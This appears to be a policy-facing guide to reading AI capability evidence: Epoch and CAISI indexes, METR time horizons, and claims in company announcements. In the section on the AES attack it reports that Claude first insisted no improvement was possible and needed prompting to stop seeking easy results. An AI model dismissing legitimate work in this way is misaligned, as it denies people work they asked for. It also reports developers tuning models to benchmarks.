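Benchmarks saturate, so no single one can track progress for long. A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number on a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses an approach taken from school examinations. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers if enough pupils sat more than one, because those pupils' results show which paper was harder.

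Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. A model with ability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α, has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as ability moves past that point.

Suppose three models take two tests, both with a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
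|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 27% |
| Y | Not tested | 50% |
| Z | 50% | Not tested |

A model scores 73% when its ability is 10 points above the test's difficulty, because 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, and 27% when its ability is 10 points below. Model X is therefore 10 points above Test A and 10 points below Test B, so Test B is 20 points harder. Y is level with Test B and Z is level with Test A, so Y is 20 points more capable than Z, although they never took the same test. If Z is at 130 on the scale, X is at 140 and Y is at 150.

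Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best explain the whole table of results. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes carry little information. It then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a range for every other model. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, has an index of 136.6 and a 90% range of 133.0 to 138.0.

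The slope helps explain why raw scores can mislead. Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on Epoch's capability index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A newspaper that reported only the ARC-AGI scores would make the same improvement look more than twice as large.

CAISI uses a simpler version of the method. (NIST's page now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so both names are worth searching for.) It estimates the difficulty of each task rather than each benchmark, and has no separate slopes. Its May assessment gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A 400-point lead on its scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, where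 odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task where DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

### What an index hides

An index is based on the assumption that models differ mainly in overall capability. In CAISI's assessment, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 199 points below Claude Opus 4.6 overall, but was only one percentage point behind on graduate-level science questions and slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. It was well behind on cyber tasks and abstract puzzles. The overall score doesn't show these differences, which is why the health ministry's card covers only cyberattack.

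The average can also miss qualities that the component tests do not measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the two models scored 17 points apart on tasks drawn from its staff's work, though they roughly tie on its index.

A combined index has the same faults as the tests it uses. If developers tune their models for public benchmarks, the combined score rises too, and the published range does not account for that. The statistical methods are also open to question. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI test data often departs from the conditions of human testing, for which these methods were developed. For example, examiners may have results from thousands of pupils, while CAISI's July index used 35 models.

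UK AISI and CAISI had to estimate Kimi K3's cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so they gave it a wider uncertainty range than other models. A chart showing only the central estimates would have hidden that extra uncertainty.

### Expressing a gap in months

Most ministers will understand the gap between two AI models more easily in months than in index points. To convert the gap to months, an analyst finds the earliest leading model that the trailing model matches and counts the time between their releases. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the leading models.

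Dividing the gap in points by the usual pace of improvement gives a rough check on a reported lag in months. Epoch AI found that the leading score on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that the gap between the best open-weight and closed models had averaged 8 points since January 2026. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months, but Epoch AI's headline lag is four months. Part of the difference comes from the lenient matching rule described earlier; under the stricter rule, the lag was six months.

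| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months |

Epoch AI's comparison of countries measures something different from its comparison of open-weight and closed models, because some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. The two CAISI figures also do not show that China gained two months between May and July, because the July assessment left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek's model had done badly. The estimated gap also depends on the index used. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the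 company Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

All these figures use public release dates. Interconnects argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to hold models for months before releasing them, while Z.ai probably takes days. If a US company held a model for three months and Z.ai released its own at once, a six-month gap between releases would mean a nine-month gap between finishing the models. Release dates are the right measure of what criminals can download, but they make Chinese companies look further along relative to US ones than they are.

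Headlines about a single ranking are a poor substitute for such estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on 17 July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading US models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results, in which the strongest US models produced the most serious kind of software attack on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

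A briefing in December 2026 can fairly summarize the Epoch AI and CAISI estimates for open-weight models as "roughly four to eight months behind in general ability." It should warn that those estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, whose release may have widened the gap. The ministry's card has a more recent reading for cyber ability, from October.

### Checklist for a published score

The answers here are for the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

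| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which model, and when? | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Who ran the test? | ARC Prize, which also designed it |
| Could the developer have trained on the questions? | Less easily than on public ones, because ARC Prize used its semi-private set |
| What was the test setup? | Adapted to OpenAI's models; the standard setup gave 62.7% |
| How much computing, and is this the best of several results? | About $19,000; the best of six reasoning settings, which ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% |
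| How does the marking work? | The game shows whether the player has won, and ARC Prize compares the number of moves with people's |
| Is there room left to improve? | Almost none, so this setup can no longer separate the best models |
| What does the test leave out? | Open-ended problems and changing rules |
| Which decision would the answer change? | Any plan that assumes AI cannot learn an unfamiliar, rule-bound task by trial |

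## Reading estimates of how long a task AI can complete

The time horizon is meant to help a minister judge how much work an AI model could take on, which a score of 99.9% on a set of games doesn't show. It measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) focused on the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

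METR's measurements of time horizons support a much narrower conclusion than the claim that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's chart has spread far beyond specialists, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people posting it as evidence for that broader claim.

### From tasks to a curve

From January 2026 until an update in November, METR used 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research problems from a set called RE-Bench. Most involved software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program could mark them. In one of Lee's two examples, a programmer takes about eight hours to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs faster on graphics chips. In the other, a programmer takes about 30 hours to repair the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that the robot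 follows curves quickly even when its wheels slip.

Each task must be one coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete it as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

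The model attempts each task six to eight times, and METR checks the results for cheating. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the one used in Epoch AI's capability index, with task length in place of difficulty. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.

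METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are very similar, so METR groups the 228 tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### Reading off the 50% and 80% horizons

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 1/2. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

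exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

t = h × 2^(−(ln 4)/b)

In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success, with a corresponding 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The first figure is about 10.3 times the second, which is 3.36 doublings. Since ln 4 is about 1.386, b is 1.386/3.36, or about 0.41. With that value, the formula predicts success at other lengths:

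| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 3 hours | 69% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

A model's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails many one-hour tasks and completes some that take a day.

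The formula will produce a horizon for any success rate, even when the data can't support it. For 99% it gives about 20 seconds, which is too unreliable to quote. In clarifications that METR published nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors explained that measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the same two numbers, h and b, determine both.

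### What a horizon does not tell you

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can run alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an employee's job. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so METR compares their work to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that software cannot grade.

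A model can consistently succeed at some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail others. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded in every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This affects how much an attacker could gain by retrying a task. Ten tries help a lot if each has its own independent chance of success, but much less if the model consistently fails the task.

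Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the work. A hospital that wants AI to update patient records may need a success rate above 98%, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. The 50% horizon is a poor guide to how long a task AI can complete that reliably.

### Why the error bars are so wide

METR publishes a 95% interval with each estimate:

| Model | When and how METR estimated it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
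|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026, revised tasks | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, corrected calculation | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The clarifications acknowledge that it is unclear whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, but a 10% lead still means little.

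METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. It therefore reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set, but leaves out errors in the human completion times and in the choice of curve.

The intervals widen as models improve, because METR needs failures as well as successes to locate a horizon. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, and no task in the set was longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes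 from extending the curve past the data. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was then 14.5 hours, to eight or twenty hours.

Unexpected failures on easy tasks can distort the estimate. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The failures had made the curve shallower, and a shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%.

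METR also recalculated its estimates without the 15% of tasks it has made public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done extremely well on the RE-Bench problems. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR explained that a handful of tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

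### Two revisions in early 2026

In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though only five of those had measured human times. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, software developed by AISI, a change that had a relatively small effect on the results.

The models had not changed, but their estimates did. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make progress look faster, so the doubling time became shorter:

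| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

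On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves (regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models, and removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Officials may find both figures in the press, but they come from the same test results. The correction probably also lengthens the recent doubling times in the table a little, since METR published them before the change.

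### How much depends on the human times

People differ widely in how fast they work. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Allowing for this might reduce the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, although METR considers the adjustment very uncertain.

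Other errors lower the estimates instead. METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, found that taking those failures into account would raise horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human completion times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

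The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. That supports METR's main reply to its critics, that the trend matters more than any single model's figure. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so doubling all the human times would double every horizon without changing the growth rate.

An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. The times for most of those tasks are estimates, and METR's Tom Cunningham points out that a consistent mistake in them could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the published data are not enough to tell whether it did.

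Estimates also depend on how motivated the people METR timed were. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition of the horizon, the task length at which models and people perform equally well. It calculates that if properly motivated people were about twice as good on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 36 minutes. The estimated date for reaching human level would shift much less, from early to late 2026.

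Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023, so the growth measured since then includes some easy gains, but these can't explain the later growth from one hour to twelve.

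### Software tasks with clean scores

METR's horizons describe a narrow range of work. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also gives the example of a physical task, making coffee, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about two minutes.

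When a test has few tasks, training a model on similar ones may also inflate its score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set used to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. HCAST's task descriptions are public, so a developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on similar contests. METR has since added tasks and keeps most of the questions and solutions private, but developers could still train their models specifically to score well on the test.

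Automatic scoring is harder to fix. Developers train models extensively on problems that a program can score, and METR scores its tests the same way. The clarifications acknowledge that a benchmark of this kind will tend to overestimate performance on real work, unless its designers can make the tasks more realistic than developers' training problems. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic checks.

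Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such charts with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own results, and officials should expect a model to manage much shorter tasks in an office than on the chart.

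### The November 2026 update

METR had been running out of hard enough tasks since the spring. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November it published new results using far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this evidence, and its title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure".

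The newest horizon for models including GPT-6 Astra is about a human working week, according to The Information's account of the update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In April, Lee expected models to reach week-long tasks in 2027 if horizons kept doubling every six or seven months.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR reported in January. That does not establish that progress has slowed, because the tasks have changed again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) wrongly attributes a doubling time of four months to the original chart. The original figure was about seven months, and a little over four months is the doubling time since 2023 on the revised tasks.

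The update also tested judgement, and the models did badly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long questioned how far benchmarks reflect real work, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. A week-long horizon on tasks with clear answers is therefore not good evidence that a model can do a week of sound policy analysis for a ministry.

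A careful briefing could say, "In November 2026, METR estimated that the best models it tested succeed about half the time at well-defined technical tasks that take a skilled person roughly a week." It should add that AI does less well at work that requires a lot of judgement. METR does not test every model, so the briefing should not call this estimate the limit of what AI can do. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR's list in spring 2026 had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

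Measuring the next generation of models will cost more. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for several weeks to do it. Longer tasks also make it less clear what a time horizon means. People usually work together on projects that last months, but METR's earlier tasks involved no interaction with other people. If a model had a three-year horizon, METR could not say whether it would match someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works alone.

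## Checking what AI companies announce about their own models

An independent evaluation like METR's takes weeks, and many models never get one, so on the day a model is released, the company's own announcement is usually the best evidence an official has.

Companies also hold data that outsiders cannot collect. RAND judged in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that frontier companies are best placed to track how much AI contributes to their own research, and that outside estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. Other facts come out only when a company chooses to publish them. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new cryptography, citing discoveries by unnamed AI companies. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were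 theirs and had come from tests of unreleased models, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026).

Officials therefore have to read company documents. The main danger in them usually comes from the company's choice of which tests to report, which rivals to include and which test setup to use. These choices can make an announcement misleading even if every figure in it is accurate, as DeepSeek's choice of tests for V4 Pro showed. Two older cases show what else can go wrong.

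### FrontierMath and o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Most rival models scored around 2%, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI's o3*. The same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper on the test acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

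Epoch AI later explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Under its contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It told only some of the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying for the work, although it could have told all of them.

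A member of Epoch AI's staff replied to the LessWrong post, apologising and saying that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Readers objected that nobody could check this. They also pointed out that a company can exploit a test without training on it, by running many experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the 25% score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own evaluation.

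In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that customers could use, which scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better test setup, more computing power or a different selection of problems (180 from an early version of the test, against 290 in the later one). The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. The 25% may well have been an accurate score for a model that customers could not use. OpenAI's access to the problems made it harder for outsiders to rule out that it had trained on them, though none of this shows that it did.

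Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work. Its current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also lists a correction that affects every older score. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. Neither the 25% nor the 10% in old briefings is comparable with a score on the corrected test.

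### Llama 4 on LM Arena

LM Arena, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors, who type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it promoted the model's high ranking there, but the ranked model was an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version held second place, while the standard version came 32nd once LM Arena had added it. The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly equal scores.

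The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and emoticons. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. According to its statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and updated its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that LM Arena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name.

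Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed early technical problems for the uneven quality users saw. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher at Meta, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was criticising a company he was leaving to found a start-up, but his account fits what LM Arena had found.

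A company can also test many versions and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on LM Arena before the release of Llama 4. Suppose all 27 had been equally good, and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, and choosing the best one before a launch is ordinary product development. But a reader needs to know how many versions the company tried and whether it released the one with the published score.

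Singh and colleagues have an interest of their own, because several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on LM Arena. They began to investigate after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer comparisons than closed models did. They disclose this, and the rules they propose would also apply to Cohere. Under these rules, LM Arena would publish every score and limit how many private versions each company could have at a time, for example to three.

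Outside testers can also make a model look worse than it is. The company Artificial Analysis at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, another Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the company's combined index.

### Two announcements that held up

Some announcements give outsiders everything they need to check the main result. In October 2026, Anthropic published one about ECDSA, a widely used method of signing digital data. The method relies on standard mathematical curves, each defined using a published number called a seed. The NSA had supplied the seeds for a US standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. The most popular theory was that an NSA employee had derived them from a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026)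 reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock.

Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program to test this and reproduced the published seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the starting times. For example, if the generator starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd sequence it produces is the seed for the curve P-256.

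Chance cannot explain such a match. There are about 63 million seconds in the two years 1997 and 1998, and none of the published seeds on Valsorda's list came later than 7,026th in its sequence. A search of that range covers fewer than 4.5 × 10¹¹ candidates. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The chance of hitting a particular one by accident is therefore at most:

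(4.5 × 10¹¹) / (1.5 × 10⁴⁸) = 3 × 10⁻³⁷

The match establishes where the seeds came from, but not how Claude found their source. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relays claims that an internal research version of Claude took less than 30 minutes and that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the joke-sentence theory. Ten Anthropic employees claimed the bounty, and Valsorda's program cannot show how much any of them contributed.

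The other announcement concerned HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had developed with one researcher. The attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a key for a small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that demonstrates the attack. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that recovering a key takes about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

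Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They knew the scheme best and had every reason to look for a mistake, but they withdrew HAWK from the competition immediately after the announcement, according to the French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*. HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to stay as secure as its designers had intended, which removed much of its appeal. The result did not put anyone's data at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK and attacks on its larger keys remained impractical.

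In both cases, the answer was hard to find but easy to check. Officials can accept a result like this within days, or within hours if a competent outsider has already checked it, because they don't have to trust the company. But if a company reports that its model completes 90% of its employees' requests, officials have to take its word for it. The company chose the requests, decided what counted as a success and kept the records, so an outsider has nothing to rerun. Even a result that anyone can check shows only that the model succeeded once, not how often it fails.

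Some results in cryptography are hard to check. In the same post, Anthropic announced a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but nobody can run it because the attacker would need the defender to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Claude came up with the attack in about a week. Two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct.

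### What "autonomously" can mean

In its summary, Anthropic describes both July results as achieved "mostly autonomously". For HAWK, Claude's agents did most of the work, while a researcher gave advice, for example on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use.

For AES, a researcher built the software that let Claude run experiments. Claude first insisted that no improvement was possible, and started looking for new ideas only after the researcher told it that models need a lot of prompting to attempt such problems. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three more substantive messages, two telling Claude to stop looking for easy results and one telling it not to switch to a different cipher.

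The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reported that the model had improved the AES attack by "autonomously discovering" a new technique. That description is fair in that no person suggested the technique. But Anthropic's own account suggests that Claude would not have found it without encouragement, and a reader might conclude the opposite from the article.

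When a company says its model did something "autonomously", officials can ask who chose the problem, who built the tools, how often a person stepped in, and who checked the result. Anthropic published enough detail to answer these questions for both attacks. If a company doesn't, officials learn very little from the word.

### Reasons to say too little

Companies can also have reasons to understate what their models can do. RAND found that companies may hesitate to share measurements of AI's role in their research because they worry about competitors, regulators and their reputation. Withholding information can also protect the public. For example, in their December statement on cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

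In the same statement, the companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Outsiders cannot check these reassurances. The companies also said they would switch their own systems to such standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, by mid-2027, years sooner than they had intended. Costly decisions like this are better evidence of how seriously a company takes a discovery than the way it describes the discovery.

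Other companies acted too, but their decisions are not independent confirmation. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting some keys based on P-256 in March 2027, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said nobody had shared the discovery with it, and Google's announcement did not mention the discoveries. The NSA's warning is stronger evidence because the companies had disclosed their findings to the US government.

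P-256 is one of the curves whose seeds Valsorda had checked in October. That check dispelled an old suspicion about how the NSA chose the seeds, but could not show that the curves had no other weakness. None of the December announcements specifies which algorithms the new discoveries affect.

### A scale for grading claims

An announcement usually mixes claims that anyone can check with claims that only the company can, so each needs its own grade.

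| Grade | How outsiders can verify the claim | How to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They can check the result itself, and someone independent has | Believe it at once, but only for what the check covers | The origin of the seeds |
| B | An outside body has tested the model | Use it, with the version, date and test setup | The released o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath |
| C | Outsiders have seen evidence that the public cannot see, or have confirmed part of the claim | Plan for it to be true, and state what is missing | AI companies have found serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography |
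| D | They cannot, because it rests on the company's own data | Attribute it to the company, and do not rely on it alone | Claude found the origin of the seeds in under 30 minutes |
| E | No test could settle it as worded | Ask for a definition or leave it out | A model works "autonomously", with no further detail |

The grade describes how well outsiders can check a claim, not how likely it is to be true. Many D claims are probably accurate. A D claim deserves more trust if it is awkward for the company, as when Anthropic admitted that Claude had at first refused to look for a better attack on AES. The scale doesn't cover company predictions, because nobody can check them until the predicted date.

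Policymakers can sometimes act on evidence with a low grade. The US government was already urging organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography before the December discoveries became public, so hospitals would need migration plans anyway. A health ministry with grade C evidence can therefore ask hospitals' software suppliers for those plans. It would need stronger evidence before ordering hospitals to disconnect systems that patients depend on.

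### The first day, week and month

On the day of an announcement, an analyst should save a dated copy, because companies sometimes edit announcements later. The analyst should then split it into separate claims, note the model version, test setup and tester for each, and grade each one. The list of tests should also be compared with the one in the company's previous announcement, because the company may have dropped a test that made its model look bad. If a minister needs a statement that day, it should begin with words such as "OpenAI reports that".

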